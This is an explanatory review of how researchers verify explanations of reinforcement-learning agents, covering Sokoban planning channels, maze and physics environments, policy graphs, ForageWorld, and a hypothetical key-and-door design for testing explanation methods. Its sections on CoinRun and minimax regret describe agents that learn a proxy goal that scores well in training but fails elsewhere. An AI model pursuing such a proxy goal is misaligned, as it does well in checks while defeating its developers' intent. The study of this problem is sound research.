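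To test this account, the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. Anyone who knows the rules can see this plan is impossible. They repeated the test at many points in 512 levels where a path had faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling the competition between directions.

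Other experiments tested whether the channel labels were correct. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

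The researchers also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the channels for box paths worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 82.5 per cent they report for a probe. For the agent's own path, the success rate was 53.2 per cent with the channels and 20.7 per cent with a probe. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that happened to be active at the same time.

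The explanation also led to a repair. On boards much larger than those used in training, paths faded before they could connect. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve some levels it had failed before.

### Does the agent prefer the shortest route?

The network extends all its candidate paths at about the same speed, so the shortest one usually connects first and then suppresses the rest. The path channels don't seem to record path length. Someone watching the agent would probably say that it prefers short routes, which is a good description of its behaviour and makes sense given the penalty for each step.

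Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations using a level with one route of 13 squares and one of 7. They set the network's initial activity to represent both routes, with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which was more strongly active when it reached the target. When they left out three squares from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

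This result comes from a single hand-made level, but it is hard to explain if the network compares lengths. In ordinary play, the two explanations nearly always predict the same route, as "seeks the coin" and "runs right" did in CoinRun. Moving objects around the board might not have separated them, because a longer route normally also takes longer to connect, so the researchers had to change the network's activity directly.

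### A game learned in a minute and a network that took years

The 2025 study describes its account as partial. Besides leaving 21 channels unidentified, it can't explain when the network switches between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Most individual kernels don't match the tidy pattern that appears when the researchers average them, although many differ only by a shift or an extra square or two.

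It is also unclear how widely the account applies. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but all had the same design. They caution that another kind of network might learn a different method. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one other design, though they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

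A person can learn the rules of Sokoban in a minute, but several papers have still not completely described one fairly small network that plays it. A simple environment doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, because the rules determine only which plans work, and training can produce a network that finds those plans in a complicated way.

The game's simplicity made each claim about the network easier to test. Researchers could label every square from a recording, draw a level with exactly two sensible routes, and recognise a plan that went through a wall. The network's design also helped, because its channels line up with the board. The same plan might be much harder to find in a network that mixed information from all the squares. A developer who wants to verify claims about internal computation should therefore choose the network as carefully as the game.

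### A maze with several targets

Mazes are at least as easy to read as Sokoban, but a small change to the task can alter what a developer finds inside the network. In a 2023 study of an agent that looked for cheese in a maze, researchers found channels that tracked the cheese and could redirect the agent by editing them. One might naturally expect a network with several targets to have a set of channels for each.

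A later study tested this with Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three keys to open locks on its way to a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The researcher recorded the agent's route through a T-shaped maze and, at every step, placed each key and the gem in turn at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent moved, these levels rose and fell almost together, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

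If the level of activity indicates the target, changing the level should redirect the agent. The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. With its activity unchanged, the agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. After the researcher added 4.8 to every value in one layer, it went to the green key in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The agent could still find its way around, but it was hard to predict which number would send it to which object.

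Maps of the activity suggested a reason. Negative values covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researcher set the values in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the edited arms even after the objects changed places, so the negative values seem to mark locations rather than kinds of object. The earlier experiment made a large shift across a whole layer, which may have pushed the network into a state that never occurs in play. This experiment is better evidence because zero is a normal value for these channels.

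The study covers one small network, mostly at a single point in its training. Sparse autoencoders didn't find a separate feature for each object here either. A developer who looked for a "blue key channel" because the cheese agent had a similar channel would probably have found nothing, even though the new maze was almost as easy to read as the old one.

### Resetting a board and rewinding a simulation

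In Sokoban, a researcher can write down any position and start the agent from it. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, argue that research on the internal workings of networks that play chess and Othello depended on this property, and that continuous physics lacks it. A square in Othello is black, white or empty, which gives a probe an unambiguous fact to detect. In a physical scene, positions and speeds vary continuously and the outcome may depend on one brief collision, so it is less obvious what a probe should read. The researcher also has to rewind a running simulation to exactly the right moment to find out what would have happened otherwise.

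Interphyre is an environment with 25 types of two-dimensional physics puzzle. It builds on *PHYRE* (2019), an earlier set of physics puzzles whose complexity was deliberately limited so that researchers could analyse reasoning more systematically. Interphyre can save the complete state of a simulation at any moment, such as when two objects touch. A researcher can then restore that state repeatedly and change one thing each time.

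One puzzle, a catapult, shows why this is useful. In one version, the successful shot relies on a deflector. Removing the deflector makes the shot fail, but shrinking the red ball that the player adds to the scene does not. In another version, the successful shot launches the target ball directly, so shrinking the red ball makes it fail and removing the deflector does not. A developer who averaged over both versions would conclude that the deflector matters somewhat, which is wrong in each case. In preliminary tests on a language model, Chandra and colleagues found that probes predicted the results of such changes better than chance only when the analysis took the strategy into account.

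These puzzles are hard to solve. Without practice, current language models almost never solve the two hardest types. When GPT-6 Astra could run experiments and keep notes on what it learned, it solved 100 per cent of one type and 76 per cent of the other. Anyone can see whether a ball has reached its goal, so success is as easy to check as in Sokoban.

The reasons for success are much harder to check by eye. According to one note from the catapult puzzle, changing the drop height by 0.25 units moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. Another describes ranges in which the ball's path responds erratically to small changes. A developer can't work out these effects by looking at the scene, and testing a sample of heights may miss some of them.

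Chandra and colleagues make this argument in support of their own environment, and they don't compare how well people verify explanations in board games and in physics. They may also put too much weight on exactness, because a saved simulation is as exact as a chessboard. The bigger difference for inspection is that a person can apply Sokoban's rules by hand. A developer can restore a saved physical scene and rerun it with one change, but still needs the simulator to find out what the change will do.

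## What happens to verified explanations when the environment grows?

Larger environments usually lack the features that let a developer follow a Sokoban plan by hand. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, its actions take longer to have effects, and many strategies may do well. The developer then needs another way to test an explanation, and has to decide whether to trust a method that worked in a small environment.

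### Scoring intentions in a kitchen

In Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen, two cooks work together to put three onions in a pot, collect the soup on a dish and deliver it to customers. An explanation of a single step, such as "the agent moved left because it was holding an onion", isn't much help in understanding what the agent is doing. Earlier policy graphs, including those Climent and colleagues tested in CartPole, give only single-step explanations.

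*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) extends the graphs with desires and intentions. A desire is an outcome the agent may be working towards, such as delivering soup. The agent has an intention when it appears committed to fulfilling a desire from its current state. People can use the extended graph to explain what the agent wants to do now, how it plans to do it, and why it would take a given action.

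The method needs only recordings of the agent's actions and the states it reached, with no access to the network or the reward. The developer chooses predicates to describe the states, and a program builds the graph from the recordings. The developer then proposes desires, and the program calculates a value for each intention at each moment. If large parts of the behaviour don't seem to serve any desire, the developer examines those parts and proposes new desires. If intentions seldom appear, the predicates may be too complicated, and the developer redesigns them.

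The graph's probabilities make it possible to calculate how likely the agent is to fulfil a desire from a given state. In a made-up example, an agent holding a dish stands beside a full pot. It fills the dish 80 per cent of the time and, when it does, delivers the soup 95 per cent of the time. If it never delivers soup after failing to fill the dish, the probability of a delivery is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76.

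A commitment threshold sets how high the value must be before the developer attributes an intention to the agent. The developer would attribute an intention to deliver soup to the agent beside the pot at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure reliability and interpretability separately. They point out that the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to understand might be misleading.

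This is better than watching the agent and guessing its purpose, because a developer who proposes the wrong desire will often get a low score. In the kitchen environment, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the scores to justify the agent's behaviour, discover unexpected behaviour and find opportunities to correct it. But a low score can also occur because the developer missed a desire or chose poor predicates, or because the agent really is acting without any apparent purpose.

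High scores can mislead too. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that only runs right nearly always reaches the coin, so the desire "get the coin" would score almost as high as "reach the right-hand end". The score measures how reliably behaviour leads to an outcome, so it can't distinguish outcomes that always occur together.

### Studying an agent as if it were an animal

In the kitchen, a developer can list the likely desires in advance. This is harder when an agent must meet several needs at once and can meet them in many ways. The Kempner Institute designed ForageWorld for this situation and borrowed its methods of analysis from research on animals.

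The agent lives in an arena of 96×96 cells but sees only a 9×11 window, about 1 per cent of the area. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Cows wander from fixed starting points and disappear when the agent eats them, so it has to leave a depleted patch and perhaps return later. A program generates a new arena for each episode.

The reward at each step depends on four quantities:

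R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

Each sign is +1 above the threshold of 5 and −1 below it. The accompanying text describes the reward as positive only when all four quantities are above the threshold, but the printed formula gives 0.5 in that case, 0.3 when one is below and 0.1 when two are below. A developer can check some claims, like this one, with simple arithmetic even in an environment this large. If an agent let itself get hungry while it explored, a developer who relied on the description would think it was giving up its whole reward, when it was giving up only two fifths.

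The researchers trained agents with a recurrent network, which carries some of its activity from one step to the next and can use it as memory. They then froze the networks and recorded the agents in new arenas. The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned to food patches by direct routes while still exploring. Most of the successful agents had covered most of the arena by the end of an episode. On average, they slept about 26 per cent of the time and ate roughly once every 95 steps.

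The researchers studied how agents choose a patch by fitting a generalised linear model, which predicts the choice from a weighted sum of facts about each patch. The facts included how often the agent had already eaten there and how close the patch was to water. The agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often, and closeness to water made no difference. The researchers describe these choices as guided by memory.

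Performance fell considerably when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with one that had no memory, which is separate evidence that the agents need it. The evidence that they use memory to avoid depleted patches is weaker. The analysis defines each choice as the situation 50 steps before the agent eats at a patch, so it seems to leave out visits on which the agent finds no cows. An agent that wandered between patches at random would also eat more often at those it hadn't emptied. To distinguish memory from random wandering, a developer could restock a depleted patch while the agent couldn't see it. An agent that relied on its memory of eating there should still tend to avoid it.

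The researchers also use decoders, which are similar to probes, to estimate from the network's activity where the agent was some steps earlier or will be some steps later. In some experiments they also trained the network to report its own position. A successful decoder is less surprising in those networks, because training rewarded them for storing the information. Agents without this extra training did as well as the others in small arenas but worse in large ones. The researchers couldn't explain the difference from the reward curves, and they attribute it to the agents' inability to keep track of their position. A developer who had tested only in small arenas might have concluded that keeping track of position didn't matter.

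In another comparison, agents that could see only what was in front of them learned faster at first than agents with the full window. The two groups behaved differently, but their final scores showed little of that difference, so scores alone are a poor guide here.

This kind of analysis produces explanations that nobody would get by watching a few episodes, but it takes much more work than inspecting a grid. Most of its results are associations between behaviour, surroundings and network activity. The most convincing results come from experiments in which the researchers removed something and the agents got worse.

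### A known best action at any size

In ForageWorld, nobody knows the best action in a given state. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) avoids this problem by creating the best policy first and building the task around it.

A state in one of their environments is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and so is an action. The optimal policy is a fixed neural network that turns any state into the best action, a*. Another fixed formula produces the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The agent's reward depends on how closely its action a matches a*:

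similarity = 1 − average absolute difference between a and a*

reward = max(0, 4 × (similarity − 0.75))

Suppose the best action is (0.6, 0.3) and the agent chooses (0.7, 0.3). The average difference is 0.05, so the similarity is 0.95 and the reward is 0.8. The best action would have received a reward of 1. Instantaneous regret, the reward an agent loses at one step by not taking the best action, is therefore 0.2. The developer can calculate it at every step, even if the environment delivers the rewards only occasionally.

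The developer can independently change the number of values in a state or an action, the frequency of rewards, and the complexity of the optimal policy. The optimal policy is nearly linear with one layer, but with many layers, similar states can require very different actions. Pleiss and colleagues use these settings to test three standard learning algorithms on one kind of difficulty at a time. In most popular benchmarks, several kinds of difficulty change together and the optimal policy is unknown.

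A low positive score is not evidence of learning, because an agent that always picks the middle value, 0.5, can earn one. Pleiss and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.75 because such an agent reaches that similarity on average, and they expect it to earn nothing. But the formula sets the reward to zero only on steps with below-average similarity and keeps it on above-average ones. With a single action value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent would earn about a quarter of the maximum, and this share falls as the number of action values rises.

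Knowing the best action also doesn't reveal why an agent chose it. Regret measures whether the agent did the right thing, but two agents can do it for different reasons. Even knowing every weight of the optimal policy doesn't help much, because the agent has its own network and may have learned another way to choose similar actions. The cleaning robot's detour was a small example of this problem.

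The environments do make it easier to test explanations on states unlike those seen in training. During training, every value in the state stays between 0 and 1, but the optimal policy is also defined outside that range. If two agents match the optimal policy inside the range but differ from each other outside it, they have learned different rules. A developer can measure how quickly each agent's errors grow with distance from the training states and check whether an explanation predicts those errors.

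These environments have two serious drawbacks for research on explanations. The numbers in a state don't stand for anything, so a person can't judge whether a reason makes sense. The best policy also earns the full reward in every state, so a mistake loses only that step's reward unless it ends the episode, and an optimal agent never has to accept a loss now for a gain later. Even with hundreds of dimensions, these environments contain nothing like a detour for dirt or a box that the agent must first push out of the way. They are most useful for showing a developer where an agent goes wrong, and therefore which actions need explaining.

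### From MiniGrid to Crafter

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, the study with the coloured objects in a room, is one of the few studies to test the same explanation method on people in both a small environment and a larger one.

The method trains extra networks, called influence predictors, alongside the agent. Each one learns about a single source of reward, c, by a rule similar to Q-learning:

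U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value bars remove the sign of the reward, so the result measures how strongly a goal or a danger influences the current state. In the small environment, built with the MiniGrid toolkit, γ was 0.5. A well-trained predictor would give 1 for an action that runs into a dangerous object, 0.5 for an action one step earlier and 0.25 for the action before that. To answer "why not go down?", a program simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. The answer might be that the route down passes through regions influenced by the dangerous blue objects and that going up seems safer.

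In the first study, 81 people predicted whether the agent would go up or down in three rooms. The researchers set up the first room so that everyone guessed wrong, and then showed the correct answer with one of three explanations or none. The results for the other two rooms were:

| Explanation | Second room correct | Third room correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of goals and dangers | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
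| Average expected reward on each route | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

The difference between the first group and the group without an explanation was statistically significant, but the first group's differences from the groups given the other two explanations were not. The groups had only about 20 people each, and many people did well without an explanation.

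The larger environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood and stone, make tools and then dig up a diamond. It had 15 influence predictors instead of two. The explanations listed the strongest influences during an action and shortly afterwards, rather than averaging over a whole route. One explanation was that the agent fetched wood from a sparse forest so that it could then build a table and a stone pickaxe, whereas in the dense forest it would have had to deal with zombies.

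The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones, so that nobody could rely on knowing Minecraft. Trees looked like rocks and zombies like ducks. Ninety-six people in three groups made an initial prediction, saw the correct answer with or without an explanation, and then made a prediction about what the agent would do next:

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
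| Strongest influences | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Expected reward of each option | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| None | 37.5% | 34.4% |

People in the first group were also better at ranking the factors that mattered to the agent. Their average squared error was 1.19, compared with 3.09 for people who saw expected rewards and 3.63 for those with no explanation. Both results were statistically significant.

So the method still helped people in the larger environment, while other explanations no longer did. But the test partly measured reading, because the explanation listed what the agent would prioritise next and people were asked what it would do next. In 41 of 96 answers, people in this group relied only on the explanation. One person answered every question correctly but still complained of not knowing the agent's goal. Others made up stories to fill the gaps, including one person who decided that the grey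 ducks were evil robots.

The researchers also had to change the form of the explanation, train the predictors differently, and simplify the game by keeping the same map in every episode. They dropped the heat map because the agent might pass the same spot several times for different reasons. The result is good evidence that a developer can adapt the general idea to a richer environment, but it doesn't show that an explanation checked in MiniGrid remains valid in Crafter.

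The researchers tested faithfulness separately. Across all states, adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones picked the agent's actual action 72 per cent of the time in MiniGrid and 73 per cent in Crafter. In MiniGrid, agreement rose to 83 per cent in states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1. A classifier that used the influences to predict the action scored 76 per cent in MiniGrid and 61 per cent in Crafter, where there were 11 possible actions.

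In Crafter, the combined influences differed from the agent's own estimates of future reward by an average of only about 3 per cent over nine test runs. Expected rewards add up, so if each predictor correctly estimates the reward from one source, their sum must be close to the estimate for all sources together. The match therefore shows that the predictors had learned well, but not that the influence named in an explanation made the agent choose one action over another. The developer would have to test that by removing the zombies or the wood.

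### A probe that worked in a corridor

A method that reads a network's internal activity depends on the network as well as the environment. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) describes his failed attempt to move such a method from a small grid to Overcooked. This is a single informal report, a blog post about work in progress, but people seldom write up failures of this kind.

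The small environment was a 9×7 grid with three corridors, left, centre and right. Two agents had to reach separate goals without colliding in a corridor, and neither knew the other's goal. Cao trained a probe, like those Bush and colleagues had used in Sokoban, to predict from one agent's network which corridor its partner would take. The probe's F1 score was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about the same as random guessing among three corridors. By the fifth step it was 0.903.

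This suggests that the network tracks its partner's intention, but there are simpler explanations. After five steps in such a small grid, the partner's position may reveal its corridor, and Cao doesn't report a comparison with a probe that reads only the visible board. Both agents also used the same network, so he warns that the information might come from the shared weights and not from watching the partner.

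The causal test failed in the small grid. Cao edited the network's activity to suggest that the partner was heading for a different corridor. The edits slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but didn't change its route. Only the edits for the right-hand corridor had more effect than random edits. Cao found the probe's score encouraging enough to move on to a larger task.

He first chose two-player Sokoban, but on levels designed for one player, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner, so there was no cooperation to explain. He then chose Overcooked, using networks that other researchers had already trained. These compressed the 5×5 board into a list of 64 numbers with no fixed place for each square. When he edited the numbers associated with a dish, the team's score fell by 20 points, but he couldn't tell where the edited numbers represented the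 dish as being, or who they represented as holding it.

Cao changed the network at the same time as the task, and the loss of a map-like layout inside the network is enough to explain why he could no longer interpret his edits. His results therefore don't show that the method worked in a small environment and failed in a large one. The 5×5 kitchen has fewer squares than the corridor grid, and in the corridor grid he had shown only that the information was present, not that the agent used it.

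### Are small environments worth the trouble?

If methods can break this easily, researchers might do better to start with realistic systems. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They list oversimplified set-ups among the reasons research on explaining neural networks has had so little practical effect. For instance, many studies of language models examine the prediction of a single word fragment, while people use the models to write long answers. They call such settings valuable as controlled testbeds but warn that the insights may not transfer. They want researchers to show that someone can act on an explanation, preferably in a large model with realistic data.

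Orgad and colleagues' argument is partly about incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful for anything. They also argue that an explanation is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis if it leads to a successful repair. They still regard exploratory work as essential to progress.

Small environments are useful because they reveal errors early and with little effort. Patterson and colleagues recommend diagnostic environments for much the same reason. If a method gives a false reason for an agent's action on a grid where the developer knows the true one, there is little point in applying it to a realistic system, where nobody knows the true reason and the same false explanation might go unnoticed.

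This argument supports using a small environment to filter out bad methods, but passing the filter doesn't guarantee that a method will work elsewhere. The filter can also reject useful methods, because some may do badly only in small environments. Sparse autoencoders didn't help with the Sokoban network, but they might be more useful in a network that doesn't already keep each direction in its own channel. Likewise, if the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun is right, a developer could wrongly reject a method that found little in a network because the network was trained on only a few fixed levels.

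Realistic settings have the opposite weakness, because a repair can succeed for the wrong reason, just as an edit can send the Sokoban agent down the long route simply by disrupting the short one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly object to judging explanations by their practical success. Success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would work on that task and fail on the next. They write about language models, but their reasoning also applies to the agent that "seeks the coin".

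They also sort evidence by the kind of claim it can support. A probe establishes an association and an edit establishes the effect of an intervention, but a claim about what would have happened in a particular case needs stronger evidence than either. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, and a common pattern was to generalise from a single kind of data. This estimate is rough because it depends on how a reader interprets words such as "encodes". By the same standard, Cao's probe score supports a claim about what the network contains, and his failed edit is a reason not to claim more.

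### What has to stay the same

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how far to generalise from them. How far they can generalise depends on what changes between the two environments. Joshi and colleagues recommend transportability, a branch of causal inference that specifies when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. They suggest using it to predict where an edit to a language model will work before making the edit.

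The basic idea is easy to apply to an agent. Suppose a developer removes a predator from many states and finds that this often changes the agent's action. If the effect depends on the kind of situation, z, the average effect in a new environment is

new average effect = Σ (effect in situation z) × (share of situation z in the new environment)

In a made-up example, removing the predator changes the agent's action in 90 per cent of states where its health is low and 20 per cent where it is high. If low and high health are equally common in the small environment, the average is 55 per cent. If health is low only a tenth of the time in the larger environment, the average falls to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20, or 27 per cent. The agent hasn't changed, and the explanation "it acts to avoid predators" is as true as before at each level of health, but it accounts for about half as much of the behaviour in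 the larger environment.

The calculation works only if the effect within each situation stays the same and the developer has measured it for every situation that matters. If the larger environment introduces a second predator, or darkness, the developer has no measurement from the small one to put into the formula. The developer also has to know which differences between situations matter. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so nobody could have measured the effect of placing it elsewhere.

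For a verified explanation to carry over, the agent also has to stay the same, but a developer who moves to a larger environment normally trains a new network there. An explanation of the old agent is at best a hypothesis about the new one, so the developer has to verify it again.

The reliability of the method might carry over to a new agent. A developer who has found that a method names the true cause in nine cases out of ten can expect a similar rate elsewhere only if the conditions that made it work still hold. A probe that reads a plan square by square needs a network whose activity lines up with the board, and Cao lost that alignment in Overcooked. A policy graph needs predicates that can express the distinctions the agent makes, and one missing concept was enough to spoil the explanations in CartPole. Influence predictors need sources of reward that a person can name. Crafter has these,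 which may be one reason the method still helped people there.

A developer can check some of these conditions before training anything. Finding out whether the error rate has changed requires testing, with at least some cases in the larger environment where the true cause is known. Developers can create such cases by planting cues, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels in Atari screens.

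## How would a developer design such an environment, step by step?

A developer who builds an environment from scratch can choose in advance which explanations it will let them tell apart. The design below is a hypothetical example, not a published experiment. It begins with a world small enough to inspect in full, then adds one feature at a time.

### Two rooms, a key and a door

Two 4×4 rooms lie side by side, joined by a single door cell in the top row, for a total of 33 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner of the left room. It can move in four directions or pick up a key from its current cell. The door opens only if the agent has the key. Reaching the goal in the right room earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

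If the key and the goal never move, a state consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, so there are at most 33 × 2 × 2 = 132 states. Only 65 of these can occur, because the agent can't open the door or leave the left room without the key. A developer could read the agent's choice in all 65 in a few minutes. But the agent could solve this world by memorising a route, so there may be no strategy to explain.

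If the key can lie anywhere in the left room and the goal anywhere in the right, there are 16 × 16 = 256 layouts and at most 33,792 states. A route memorised in one layout will usually fail in another, but one fixed list of actions works in all 256. The agent can visit every cell of the left room and try to take a key in each, then go through the door and visit every cell of the right room. This takes at most 48 actions and requires no observations. An agent that uses its observations can solve any layout in at most 18 actions, so the developer should end episodes well before step 48.

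### Adding a key that doesn't fit

To make the agent choose between keys, the developer adds a second key, of another colour, that doesn't open the door. The agent can take only one key and has to keep it, so taking the wrong one makes the episode unwinnable. There are now 16 × 15 × 16 = 3,840 layouts. The agent can hold no key, the matching key or the wrong key, which gives at most 33 × 3 × 2 × 3,840 = 760,320 states. The fixed sweep now fails in half the layouts, even without a step limit, because it takes whichever key it meets first.

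There are 760,320 states, too many for a person to read, but the rules are only a sentence or two longer. A program can also run the agent in all 3,840 layouts and record which key the agent takes in each.

Suppose one explanation is that the agent takes the key that matches the door, and a rival explanation is that it takes the nearest key. If the matching key is always nearer in training, both predict the same choices, and recordings from training can't show which is correct. If the developer places the keys at random instead, the wrong key is nearer in 106 of the 240 possible arrangements, the matching key is nearer in another 106, and the two are equally near in the remaining 28. The explanations then predict different choices in 44 per cent of layouts, or exactly half if the developer leaves out the ties.

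If the door is always yellow, an easily overlooked third explanation, "takes the yellow key", predicts the same choice as "takes the matching key". Letting the door be either colour makes the two predictions differ whenever the door isn't yellow, but doubles the numbers to 7,680 layouts and 1,520,640 states.

### How often should the explanations disagree in training?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. Ties count under this definition, because an agent that takes the nearest key might pick the wrong one. With ties included, 56 per cent of the random layouts are distinguishing.

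They prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can score as close to the best possible as training is likely to get. In the example of the two rooms, suppose the wrong key is nearer in 1 per cent of training layouts and the matching key is nearer in the rest. An agent that always takes the nearest key still succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and training may never correct such a small loss.

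In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in a maze or to open chests with keys. Most training levels in the chest game had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them. With ordinary training, agents in this game kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the maze, the threshold was also about 10 per cent when the cheese was usually in a corner, but only about 1 per cent when it usually lay on a dish. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had been enough.

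Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. With the strongest version, which calculated the best score exactly, the agent learned the right goal even when very few of the original levels were distinguishing. When the method instead estimated the best score from earlier attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. In the two rooms, a program can find the shortest solution to any layout almost instantly, so the developer could use the exact version.

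The developer may, however, want an agent that follows the wrong rule. Training one agent with the matching key always nearer and another with the keys placed at random may lead them to choose differently. Running both in every layout will show whether they do, and if they do, a good explanation method should describe them differently. Researchers who test tools on language models also plant behaviours by training, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

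### Checking a sample

A program can count which keys the agent takes, but some methods produce a new explanation for every decision, and a person has to judge those. With thousands of layouts, the developer can check only a sample of these explanations.

For each check, the developer picks a layout at random, lets the agent take a key and reads the explanation. If the explanation is that the agent took the yellow key because the door is yellow, the developer changes the door to blue, leaves both keys where they are and reruns the episode. An agent that matches colours should now take the blue key, while one that takes the nearest key, or always the yellow one, should make the same choice as before.

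If n independent checks reveal no error, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula to bound the rate of harmful side effects that no patient in a small trial has suffered. At an error rate π, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of π that makes this chance 5 per cent. The bound is about 5 per cent after 60 clean checks and about 1 per cent after 300.

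The checks have to be independent, so sixty decisions from one episode don't count as sixty checks. The bound also applies only to the kind of layout the developer sampled.

Vets have a similar problem when they try to show that a herd is free from an infection. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that the simplest calculations assume that the test is perfect and that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. They say these assumptions usually don't hold, and suggest testing the animals most at risk. The developer could likewise run more checks on layouts where the wrong key is nearer, and report the result for those layouts separately.

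### Planting false explanations

Checkers can also make mistakes, such as misreading a layout, changing the wrong object or accepting a reason because it sounds right, without rerunning anything. To estimate how often this happens, a colleague can add false explanations to the sample without telling the checker which they are. For example, if the door test has shown that the agent matches colours in a layout, the colleague can replace the explanation with "it took this key because it was nearest".

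Suppose the checker catches 20 of 40 planted explanations. Each check then has only half the chance of revealing a real error, so the developer divides the bound by 0.5:

| Clean checks | Upper bound if the checker misses nothing | Upper bound if the checker misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Restoring the original bounds would take about twice as many checks. Forty planted explanations also give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. The share the checker catches could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent, and at 34 per cent the bound after 60 clean checks would be about 14 per cent.

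Airports have long tested screeners this way. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88 per cent of these pictures. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An absurd explanation would be just as easy to spot, so planted ones should resemble the mistakes the explanation method is likely to make.

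They should also be as well written as the real ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users rated one kind of explanation for a language model's answers as helpful 83 per cent of the time. But the more convincing the explanations were, the worse users were at noticing wrong answers.

The developer should plant several kinds of error, because a checker may catch one kind every time and another never, and a single average would hide the difference. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model as the checker on models that predict patient outcomes and contained planted flaws. The checker could only query the models. In all three runs, it found a flaw that reversed the effect of age on the risk of death. In another model, it missed a reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder in all three runs.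 That flaw changed predictions for fewer patients and by smaller amounts.

Planting many errors can make checkers look better than they are, because people overlook rare things more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1 per cent of images rather than 50 per cent. If explanations followed the same pattern, a checker who missed 12 per cent of frequent planted errors would miss about half of the rare real ones. The developer should therefore plant errors sparingly, even though checkers will then have to review more explanations in total. It also makes sense to train checkers first, as in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where participants practised on 20 cases with feedback before the 20 that counted.

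### Building it in Minigrid

Minigrid is a free library for building grid worlds from tiles. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues explain in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023) that they kept it simple so that users could understand all of an environment's code and change it. By default, nothing happens by chance once the layout is set.

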